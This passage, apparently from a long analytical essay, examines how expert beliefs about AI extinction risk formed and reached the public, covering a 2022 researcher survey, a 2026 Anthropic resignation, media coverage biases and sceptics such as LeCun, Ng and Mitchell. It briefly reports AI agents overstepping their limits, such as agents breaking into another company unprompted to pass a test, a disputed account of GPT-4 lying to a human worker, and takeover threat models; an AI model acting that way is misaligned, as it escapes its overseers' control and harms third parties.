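A wave like this looks the same from outside as an information cascade, because both start with a few names and end with a rush of signatures. In Kuran's model, the last person to speak believes the claim as much as the first, whereas in a cascade the later signatories may have leaned against the claim before they signed. A record of private opinions from before the rush could help to tell the two apart.

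### What language researchers thought in 2022

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. Respondents said whether they agreed with about 30 statements and guessed what share of active researchers in the field would agree, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The results cover 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

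Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. If these respondents were typical of the 6,323 researchers who met the same publication requirement, more than 2,000 people in one branch of AI held this view before ChatGPT existed. That is several times as many people as had signed the extinction statement when it came out.

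The respondents may not have been typical, since they were only about 5% of those researchers, and Michael and colleagues suspected that they included too many Americans and Twitter users. The statement is also weaker than a belief in extinction risk, because it says only that the outcome is "plausible", without giving a probability, and it would cover a faulty warning system that started a nuclear war. However, some respondents commented that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder wording.

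Most of the worried respondents also expected their field to do more good than harm. A researcher with both views has no obvious reason to raise the alarm, so her silence in 2022 needn't mean she was afraid to speak.

The guesses are a more direct test of Kuran's explanation. If many researchers had been hiding their concern, their colleagues should have underestimated how common it was. Respondents certainly misjudged one another on other subjects:

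| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Most published research in the field is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
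| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

The error of 30 percentage points about scaling was the largest in the survey. Respondents were much more accurate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the broad abilities of a person, although Michael and colleagues left the definition open. 58% thought AGI should be an important concern for the field, and 57% thought recent work was a significant step towards it. Respondents predicted a similar split, so they knew that the subject divided them.

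Respondents don't seem to have badly underestimated each other's concern about catastrophe either. Michael and colleagues found only two statements that were noticeably more controversial than respondents had expected, and both were about whether language technology needs knowledge from linguists or other experts. If respondents had thought that hardly anyone was worried about a catastrophe, the statement about it would have been a third, since 36% agreed with it.

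The average guess can be accurate even when many people think few others share their view. On whether governments should regulate the technology, 41% agreed and the average guess was about right, but 31% of respondents guessed that fewer than 20% would agree. The averages also overstate any guess below 10%, because Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint, and the lowest midpoint was 10%. If guesses about catastrophe were as spread out as those about regulation, some worried researchers could easily have thought that very few others shared their concern, and under Kuran's model they would have been slow to speak up.

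### Hiding an opinion or not having one

Researchers who had never considered the danger had no concern to hide. Early in 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Gates presented the main arguments about losing control of AI, and the researchers were split on whether the arguments were sound. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only about four in ten had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

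When Gates contacted the interviewees again some months later, about half of those who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People whose beliefs can be changed by one conversation probably weren't hiding a firm opinion. A private interview is also a good place to admit an unpopular worry, yet many interviewees raised objections instead.

Some people have testified directly to stigma. Hendrycks, for example, called the extinction statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders. But he was promoting the statement, and a story about silenced experts made its signatures more newsworthy. Michael and colleagues offer more neutral support. They found that respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues thought most of the field's research was dubious, and so suggested that the critics may be less likely to speak in public. If researchers held back about the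 quality of published papers, they could well have held back about extinction, which sounds much stranger.

Bengio's account of himself doesn't fit well with the idea that researchers were hiding their concern. He said he had been looking the other way, which suggests he hadn't formed an opinion to hide. He had also signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, so he was not afraid to be publicly associated with the subject. Still, stigma could have affected what he thought about as well as what he said. A researcher who knows colleagues will laugh at a question has a reason not to spend time on it, and may honestly report years later that she had no opinion.

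Hinton voiced concern about AI while he was still at Google. Two years after joining, he gave the *New Yorker* his bleak opinion about controlling a more intelligent AI, and in March 2023 he told CBS about his shorter timeline. His wish to speak freely after leaving suggests that he had been holding back, but if he concealed anything, it was probably how alarmed he had become that winter, and for a few months at most.

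The evidence from 2022 suggests that mild concern was common and that researchers would admit to it if asked. Very few had made it a priority. Preference falsification may explain why so many spoke up within a few weeks of one another in 2023, but there is little sign that a large group had been secretly terrified.

### What an old belief adds

Whether the beliefs were old or new changes what an observer should learn from 2023. Suppose the same 300 out of 1,000 researchers were worried in both 2022 and 2023, but only 10 said so in the first year and 200 in the second. The observer should learn only that she had underestimated how many researchers were worried, since GPT-4 persuaded no one. If she mistook the increase for 190 conversions, she would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 was extremely persuasive evidence of danger.

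Correcting the mistake of treating silence as evidence of safety can still raise an observer's estimate of the risk. In an earlier example, one expert's silence lowered her probability from 5% to about 3.8%, because she assumed that worried experts were more likely to speak. If the expert would have kept quiet whatever he believed, his silence was not evidence of safety, and she should return to 5%. She can then count his actual opinion as well.

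A researcher who was already worried in June 2022 can't have been swayed by ChatGPT or Hinton's interviews, so her opinion also has an advantage over more recent ones. But she had to base it on arguments and weaker systems, without the evidence GPT-4 later provided. The best evidence would come from following the same researchers over time. The AI Impacts surveys, discussed in a later section, come closest to that.

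### Jacob Coxon's claim about executives

On 8 September 2026, Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people "express fear privately" (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026).

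This is an allegation of preference falsification, but it can only be about how strongly the executives feel. Altman and Amodei had signed the extinction statement three years earlier. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had said only days before that AI was entering a scary and uncontrollable phase. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on the *Wall Street Journal*'s coverage, also mentions repeated public warnings from Amodei and other Anthropic executives. So Coxon was telling people who followed AI that the executives were more frightened than they sounded. That claim is hard to check because the posts quoted by TheWrap don't identify any of the executives or repeat what they said.

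Coxon didn't think everyone in the industry was hiding their concern. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which is close to what Bengio said about himself. He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

### Who backed him up

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied within minutes, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*. He wrote that Coxon was correct and personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought the risk from existing models was low, but he worried that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would emerge from systems that improve themselves.

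Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI, also agreed, in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

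The condition in Williams's estimate matters a great deal. Someone who puts the risk at 70% without regulation and 5% with it, and sees an 80% chance that regulation arrives in time, has an overall estimate of only 18%. The Free Press Journal attaches the same condition to Hubinger's figure, but the post that TheWrap quotes contains no condition. Comparing the two numbers directly could greatly exaggerate how much the two men disagree.

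Hubinger and Marks confirmed what they and their colleagues believe, but in the posts quoted in the press, neither said that executives tell journalists one thing and their staff another. Marks's remark about seniority makes that part of Coxon's account more plausible, although executives can be more worried than their staff without hiding it.

Anthropic didn't immediately comment on the resignation, according to Reporter.gr. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* summarises the views of critics who objected that extinction scenarios depend on enormous assumptions and distract from present problems such as scams and lost jobs. These critics were disputing the danger, and even if they are entirely right, Coxon could still have described his colleagues' beliefs accurately.

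Some of the people who supported Coxon had made their worries public long before. A 2022 list by Michael and colleagues of publications explaining why AI might cause a catastrophe includes a 2019 paper that Hubinger co-wrote and a 2016 paper by Amodei and others. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also backed Coxon's warning. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, calls him a longstanding believer in the risk and quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hubinger and Christiano have not changed their minds about whether AI is dangerous, so the main new information in their support is that they now think the danger is close.

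Hubinger's most informative statement was probably that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He leads that research, so he should know. The admission was also awkward because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning could complicate the sale. He has no special record of estimating the chance of extinction, so his 10% estimate deserves much less weight than his description of what his team hasn't solved.

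### What Coxon gave up

Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, or become his to keep. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Mills pointed out that other researchers, particularly at Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested. By this measure, Coxon's resignation was a costlier signal than Hinton's.

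But he kept his shares in OpenAI. When the political scientist Robert Reich asked him about them at a Stanford event, he answered "I like money, bro" and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He hasn't said how much they are worth. The shares give him mixed incentives, since trouble at Anthropic could help OpenAI, but the industry-wide slowdown he wants would probably hurt it. The blogger Zvi has reported that Coxon pledged to donate his equity. If he does, the shares will no longer be much of a reason to doubt his testimony.

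Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said about his own fears. It is weaker evidence about what executives believe, because he could have misread them. It also doesn't make his predictions inside information. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected it would eventually have to "cut corners" under pressure, but outsiders can make that prediction too.

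He was also less certain about leaving than his posts suggested. At Stanford, he said he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. That makes his resignation look like a slightly smaller sacrifice, since he may not have left the industry for good. But if he had only been trying to win an argument, he would have had good reason to keep those doubts to himself.

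### When colleagues expect alarm

Kuran's model works in either direction, so where most people are worried, those who aren't have a reason to hide it. Anthropic has a reputation for taking AI risk seriously, and Coxon moved there from OpenAI because of that reputation. An employee there who privately puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may find it easier to appear to agree than to tell a team of safety researchers that they are exaggerating.

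This could explain part of what Marks said about seniority. Senior employees may be more worried because they have seen more of the evidence. But they may also have joined when the company was smaller and attracted mainly worried people, or have found that colleagues listen to them more when they sound concerned. Worried employees may also be more likely to stay. Suppose a company hires 100 people and half of them are worried. If 10% of the worried employees and 30% of the others leave each year, about 36 worried and 17 unworried employees remain after three years. The worried share rises from 50% to 68% without anyone changing their mind. Resignations like Coxon's lower that share, so to interpret it, an outsider would need to know who leaves and why.

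Coxon himself gave a reason to doubt what executives say in private. At Stanford, he claimed that the leading AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down" to keep their employees from leaving. If he is right, executives have a motive to exaggerate their worry to staff, even if they play down the danger to journalists, and Coxon was on staff until September. The fear he heard in private therefore doesn't prove that the executives were afraid, though they may have been. A frightened executive might still refuse to slow down because he is more frightened of a competitor.

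He also told Mills that people at the labs sometimes show "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps them justify pushing ahead. So he accepts that his colleagues can talk one another into exaggerated fears, at least about their rivals. He didn't explain why they couldn't have exaggerated their fear of extinction in the same way.

Pressure to sound alarmed can't easily explain everything people said that week. Williams gave the highest number even though he works at OpenAI, where, by Coxon's account, many people haven't taken the stakes to heart. Hubinger was also speaking to the public, including investors, not just to colleagues who would approve.

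The method Michael and colleagues used in 2022 could settle much of this. In an anonymous survey, an outside researcher could ask employees at each company for their own estimate of extinction risk and their guess at their colleagues' average estimate. If people at Anthropic typically answered 3% for themselves and guessed 15% for their colleagues, many of them would be hiding their doubts. The reverse answers would mean they were hiding their fear, as Coxon said their bosses do.

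## Which changes of mind reach the public?

Coxon's resignation made news in India and Greece as well as the United States. If one of his colleagues had become less worried about AI that week, she would probably have stayed in her job, and few reporters would have heard about it. News coverage can therefore give a lopsided picture of how experts are changing their minds, even if every story is accurate.

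### Six alarms for every reassurance

Suppose that over a year, 10 out of 100 experts become more worried about AI and 8 become less worried. If the press reports half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the public hears about 5 experts who became more worried and, on average, 0.8 who became less worried. The reported ratio is about 6 to 1, while the true ratio is 1.25 to 1.

An observer who knows the two reporting rates can correct for them by dividing each count by its rate (5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 and 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8). Without the rates, she can't work out the true counts, because very different situations would produce the same news. The table assumes 1,000 experts and that she has read about 50 alarms and 8 reassurances.

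| Share of alarms reported | Share of reassurances reported | Actual alarms | Actual reassurances | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 16 | 6.25 to 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 100 | 80 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 50% | 5% | 100 | 160 | 0.63 to 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 500 | 16 | 31 to 1 |

The correction also needs a fair number of stories to work. With only 100 experts, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that the press reports none of the 8 who became less worried. In that case, even an observer who knew the reporting rates would divide zero by a tenth and estimate that nobody had become less worried.

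The filter affects how many alarms an observer should expect to hear, but it doesn't make any single alarm weaker evidence. If the press reports half of all alarms whether or not the danger is real, the half cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Suppose 12 experts in 100 would become more worried and 6 less worried if the danger is real, compared with 8 and 10 if it isn't. Each alarm then has a ratio of 1.5 and each reassurance a ratio of 0.6. An observer who hears of five alarms and one reassurance might multiply the six ratios to get about 4.6, and raise her estimate that the danger is real from 5% to 19%.

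However, she should have expected to read about six alarms if the danger is real and four if it isn't. Five is halfway between. Once she includes the 94 experts she read nothing about, the combined ratio is about 0.92, and her estimate stays just under 5%.

Someone could roughly estimate how often changes of mind make the news by choosing fifty researchers in advance, looking up everything they had said over several years, and checking which of their changes of mind were reported. This would still miss anyone who changed their mind without saying so, which is why surveys are useful.

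### What makes a change of mind newsworthy

An expert's fame probably matters most in whether the public hears about their change of mind. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* reports how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in each country up to September 2019. In the United States, ten people got 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the 150 got none. The top ten therefore averaged about 33 times as many mentions each as the other 140. If coverage of changed minds is similarly concentrated, the public hears about very few of them.

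The 16% of academics with ties to industry got 65% of the mentions, perhaps because companies have large press offices, or because they hire people who are already well known. Citations didn't predict who got mentioned. Journalists also told the Reuters Institute that they go back to people who speak well, and some admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, so one interview can lead to many stories.

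LeCun is about as famous as Hinton and Bengio, so fame alone doesn't favour either side. But it does encourage the public to treat a few people as if they were the whole field. Hinton himself has objected to this, according to Zhao (2025), saying that the media's habit of crediting one person is almost always misleading in science, and that without him AI would have arrived only a week or two later.

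A resignation also helps a change of mind reach the public, because it happens on a particular day and looks like a sacrifice. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton said he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns". When Nicholas Thompson later asked him about leaving Google, Hinton began with "First, let me get something straight" and said he had several reasons, including his age (Digital Watch transcript). Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, wrote more dramatically that GPT-4 gave Hinton an "epiphany" that led him to "defect" from Google. Gardels also explained Hinton's argument about digital copies in some detail, so a dramatic story can still include the reasons for an expert's change of mind.

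Probabilities are easy to quote, but quoting one alone can make a reassuring change of mind sound alarming. Suppose a leading researcher lowers her estimate of extinction risk from 5% to 2%. A newspaper could accurately report that a leading expert sees a 2% chance of human extinction, and most readers would find that frightening. They would need her old estimate to recognise it as good news.

### From "lost" to "wracked with regret"

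A BBC headline of 31 May 2023 said that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies. In his essay, he writes that he had called the situation "challenging, emotionally speaking", and that he had been changing his mind about whether his research, on its current course, fitted his values.

Other reports of the interview complicate his denial. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, quotes him as telling the BBC, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Landymore gives the same words in *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*. Both relied on the BBC, so they don't independently confirm what he said. Bengio may have said he felt lost, but not over his life's work, in which case the headline was right about the feeling but wrong about its cause. His essay doesn't settle this because it doesn't mention the shorter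 remark.

The story became more dramatic as other outlets repeated it. Pringle's headline described the feeling as regret, although none of the quotations in her article mentions regret. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* also says he expressed regret over his life's work, and Landymore's headline describes him as wracked with regret. City AM's *AI 'godfather' feels 'lost' over life's work* mentioned his feelings and the warning about extinction in the same headline.

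The journalists had some basis for writing about regret. Landymore reports that Bengio would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how quickly AI would develop. But saying he was wracked with regret is a much stronger claim, and it could mislead readers into trusting his warning more, because it seemed so painful for him, or less, because he seemed too upset to think clearly.

Pringle's article also misled readers about how many experts were worried. It opened by saying that all three Turing laureates had begun warning the industry to slow down, and reported only near the end that LeCun rejected calls for a delay. If an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a dismissal a ratio of one half, as in the earlier example, a reader who stopped after the opening would multiply her odds by 8, while one who finished the article would multiply them by 2.

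### When converts become more hopeful

Bengio's recent optimism is a second change of mind. Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* that he felt "desperate" three years earlier and had no idea how to solve the problem. His work on Scientist AI has since made him very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He thinks other researchers could build more capable systems on top of Scientist AI, or use it to supervise AI agents.

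He admitted that his view isn't common among researchers who focus on catastrophic risk, and he still thinks people could misuse a safe method.

Hinton has become more optimistic too. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in a conversation quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety*, that a year or two earlier he "couldn't see any possibilities". He gave two reasons for the change: it might be possible to design AI that cares about people, and it might be possible to use Bengio's technique of building systems that only make predictions. Since the second reason comes from Bengio, observers shouldn't count the two men's new optimism as fully independent.

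Meanwhile, both men have been struck by how fast AI is improving. Bengio told Goldman that the abilities of AI agents had progressed "in an exponential way". According to Zhao, Hinton said in late 2025 that progress was faster than he had expected and that people might not have enough time to learn to live safely with superintelligence. An article about only one of these changes would make them sound much more hopeful or much more worried than they are.

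Hinton's more hopeful remarks were easy to miss. The interview with Kantrowitz had a title about AI already being conscious. In August 2025, Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts. Shein's headline placed the idea "Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity", and Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* led with the warning, but Rogelberg (2025) led with the proposal in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Fortune published Rogelberg's article and Goldman's interview, as well as a piece in which Bengio warned that AI systems might choose a person's death to preserve their goals.

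These headlines are too few to show how often the press reports good news about AI risk. They do suggest that a hopeful change of mind can get plenty of coverage and still reach readers as another warning. The headlines weren't false, since Hinton kept warning about the danger while he made his proposal.

Less famous people have changed their minds too, but the public is less likely to hear about it. The people in the Effective Altruism Forum post who came to expect slower AI progress, for example, had become less convinced of one route to catastrophe, though they may have stayed worried about others. The public can also miss people who become more worried. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) notes that Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, had recently become more sceptical of AI's rapid development. He is a leading voice in the Swedish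 debate, but far less famous than Hinton.

Some changes of mind are hard to classify. A sceptic might decide that human-level AI is ten years away instead of fifty, while still expecting people to control it. A headline about his new estimate would be accurate, but readers could easily conclude that he had become worried about extinction.

### Who the newspapers quote

Studies of who gets quoted in newspapers don't find the abundance of worried scientists we would expect if newspapers mostly wanted alarming opinions. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues analysed articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024. They counted 1,247 quoted speakers, of whom 30% came from business, 30% from science and 12% from politics. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32 times, together only about 5% of the total.

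Lüders and colleagues also classified speakers by what they knew about AI. At first, the newspapers mainly quoted people who used the technology or felt its effects. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, people who develop AI made up 35% of those quoted and people who assessed its ethics 18%, while users and others affected fell to 15%. The letter may have led journalists to quote more people with relevant expertise for a while, but the timing could be a coincidence. The classification is somewhat uncertain because two coders didn't always agree.

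The *New York Times* relied more heavily on industry sources. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people the newspaper quoted in a sample of articles from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. The newspaper tended to present experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians. The German and American figures aren't directly comparable, because Barakat's sample wasn't limited to text-generating AI. People in industry can also worry about extinction, as Altman's signature shows. Neither study counted how many speakers had changed their minds, so neither provides the reporting rates an observer needs.

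Opinion pages filter experts differently, since the writers usually volunteer. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 Swedish opinion articles about AI published up to October 2023. Only 11 were mainly about long-term or existential risks, compared with 31 about more immediate ones. None of the computer scientists in the sample wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles. The computer scientists may just have preferred to write about other things, so the articles don't show whether they were worried about extinction. One of the researchers had written two of the articles, including one that called fears about AI a distraction from the real problems, so her colleagues classified those two.

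Studies of tone are also mixed. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading US dailies were generally cautious about AI but paid more attention to its current effects than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own products. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American news is more negative than news elsewhere, both about AI and in general. If so, part of the filter is a general preference for bad news, which would give alarms about AI more space even if the danger were negligible.

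### Alarms that employers keep quiet

Employers can discourage experts from making their worries about AI public. A researcher who becomes worried may fear losing her job, her shares or her friends at work if she says so. A non-disparagement agreement, in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company, can keep her quiet even after she leaves. The agreement doesn't stop a colleague from telling reporters that the company is handling the risk well. If it also forbids her to mention that it exists, outsiders can't tell whether she is silent because of the agreement or because she has no criticism to make.

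Hinton's wish to speak freely after leaving Google and the complaints of retaliation in the 2024 letter from OpenAI staff suggest that employees of AI companies face pressure not to voice concerns. But we can't tell from these examples how many warnings companies have suppressed.

Motivated cognition may keep some people from becoming alarmed. Bengio told Goldman that people at AI companies come to see their work as inherently beneficial and avoid thoughts that threaten this self-image. If he is right, even an anonymous survey of employees would miss part of the effect, because respondents would honestly report that they weren't worried.

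The press can also protect an industry. In a study described by Bruinsma and colleagues, Guillaume Dandurand and others argue that mainstream Canadian media were reluctant to cover AI controversies because the country was promoting its AI industry as a national priority. The North American media's overall preference for bad news may therefore be weaker where journalists see AI as a source of national pride.

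Among employees of AI companies, the two filters could cancel out. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 researchers become more worried and 8 less worried, as in the first example, but pressure from the company silences 8 of the 10. The press reports half of the remaining two alarms and a tenth of the eight reassurances. The public then hears about 1 alarm and 0.8 reassurances on average, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 8. An observer who corrected only for the press would estimate 2 alarms and 8 reassurances, and wrongly conclude that most of the researchers who changed their minds had become less worried. She should therefore correct news about company researchers differently from news about professors, whose employers usually have less reason to keep them quiet.

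## What did the eminent researchers who rejected the warnings say?

LeCun and Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, get into the news as easily as Hinton and Bengio, and neither has come to fear extinction since 2023. Other well-known sceptics mainly object to how much attention the subject gets, or to how much authority famous scientists have over it. Counting every sceptic as believing that AI is safe would attribute to some of them a claim they didn't make.

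### LeCun on turbojets and orangutans

LeCun explained his confidence to The Hub, a Canadian news site, before a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem". He thought language models lacked essential components of human-level intelligence and would still lack them if made bigger. Since nobody had invented the right design yet, he argued, asking how to make it safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930.

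He expected developers to start with systems much less intelligent than people and run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they could switch a program off. He expected them to drop any design they couldn't make safe, as engineers had dropped nuclear-powered cars.

Bengio, interviewed for the same series, said he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because the world had spent decades doing little about climate change. His reply is a good one for laws and institutions, which governments can prepare without knowing the final design. It is weaker for technical safety, where LeCun has a point. But nuclear cars are a convenient example, because governments that had no use for them kept building nuclear weapons out of fear of what their rivals would do.

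LeCun also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In his view, people have that drive because they evolved in hierarchies, as baboons and chimpanzees did. He said that orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody, and that engineers can build machines without it.

LeCun's argument answers the fear of an AI with ambitions, but Bengio shares Hinton's worry about subgoals, which could lead an AI to seek control whether or not it cares about rank. Tegmark pointed out that people cut down rainforests for money and drove species extinct as a by-product. Orangutans have suffered from this logging, though the loggers had no wish to dominate them. LeCun could still be right if engineers can reliably make machines subservient, but that depends on what training can achieve, and the behavior of apes is not evidence about that.

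He also bet that autoregressive language models, which write text one piece at a time, would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable systems that could reason and perhaps plan. The bet runs until June 2028. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still building their agents on language models, so he needs a rapid change to win. He could object that developers have added so much to these models that they are no longer what he meant, and his wording was loose enough to allow that.

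Another of his remarks has held up less well. He said it was hard enough to keep a top system running for an hour without crashing, as evidence that AI was not about to take over the world. In July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, OpenAI's agents spent roughly two and a half days involving Hugging Face in their attempt to pass a test. That is far from taking over the world, but the limitation he cited no longer applies.

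### Ng and the missing route to extinction

A week after the extinction statement came out, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he could see how AI might spread bias, destroy jobs or concentrate power, but not how it could kill everyone. He respected Hinton and Bengio, so he promised to keep an open mind and talk to people who might explain it to him.

At its strongest, his objection is that nobody can assess or prevent a danger that nobody has described. An engineer who thinks a bridge will fall should be able to say which part will fail. Tegmark described three routes to The Hub. An AI could relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human ones. A malicious person could tell an AI to kill as many people as possible. Or companies and armies that hand decisions to AI could outcompete those that don't, until people are no longer in control.

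Ng could reply that these are only outlines, because Tegmark leaves the AI to choose how to kill. Worried researchers often answer that a beginner can't predict which moves a chess champion will use to beat him, but can be sure of losing. That comparison is reasonable if AI becomes as superior to people as a champion is to a beginner, but anyone who doubts that it will has no reason to accept it.

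Ng also endorsed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's argument that new technologies always set off a moral panic. People once feared that elevators caused brain fever and that recorded sound harmed babies. These examples come from a website that collects such fears. Correct warnings, such as those about asbestos, wouldn't fit the collection, so it can't show how often warnings are wrong. Ng acknowledged that this wave of fear was different because prominent scientists were behind it.

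He had a better argument by October 2026. He said that people can't control aeroplanes perfectly, but engineers repeatedly found and fixed problems until they could control the planes pretty well, and that AI is in the middle of the same process (NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026)). Every aviation disaster has left people alive to investigate it, so the comparison is reassuring only if AI's failures are also small enough to learn from and its worst failure comes after many lesser ones that point to it.

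Ng's opinion has been stable for more than a decade, so his 2026 remarks are hardly new evidence. In 2015 he compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #5*). In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science", while accepting that AI brings real cybersecurity threats (Asianet Newsable, *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*). He had told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023, according to Constantin's *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (2026).

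### Mitchell and the Munk Debate

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that AI systems are tools without desires or agency. She told The Hub about a *New York Times* report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to the worker. Mitchell looked into it and found that a person had suggested using a worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't access the web.

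Mitchell's correction was a good reason to distrust dramatic stories in 2023, but it is a poor guide to 2026, when agents with internet access broke into another company without anyone telling them to. She could still say that those agents had no desires, though a system evidently doesn't need desires to do things its developers never intended.

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell on the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) summarises their positions in a table. Von Wendt describes himself as heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, but his table usefully shows how little LeCun and Mitchell had in common.

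| Question | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI far surpass people in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
| Could malicious users cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | No, the good side will have better AI | No, AI won't make existing threats much worse |
| Could a rogue AI cause one? | Yes | No, people won't build unsafe AI | No, AI will be subhuman for a long time |

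Catastrophe requires both sceptics to be wrong, so their disagreement with each other doesn't refute them. Suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that Mitchell is right that AI will stay below human level and, if she is wrong, a 70% chance that LeCun is right that people will control it. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. But LeCun's expert opinion is also evidence against Mitchell's premise, so the observer shouldn't count them as two endorsements of the same argument.

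LeCun compared the risk from AI to the risk of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark put at about 1 in 100 million. Hardly any argument can support that much confidence. If there is a 1% chance that LeCun's reasoning is mistaken, and a 1% risk of extinction in that case, the total risk is at least 1 in 10,000.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience accepted the resolution and 33% rejected it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the final votes by email. The result in a recording of the event was 61% in favour, but the organisers later corrected this to 64%. The side that gains votes wins, so Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the resolution, although most voters still accepted it.

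Even the small swing may have had nothing to do with the arguments. If one voter in ten on each side switched at random, the worried side would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, falling from 67% to about 64%, because it started with more voters to lose. Nobody knows how many people replied to the email. If 500 did, chance alone could easily move the result by four points. People who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

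The vote shows that four able speakers barely shifted an audience that said it was open to persuasion. Bengio told the audience that he had long expected superhuman AI to be far off and had changed his mind, but they didn't visibly move towards his side. Because four people spoke, his change of mind could have helped his side while something else hurt it. Even a larger swing wouldn't have shown who was right, since the audience was judging arguments that the speakers themselves couldn't settle.

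### Heroes and present harms

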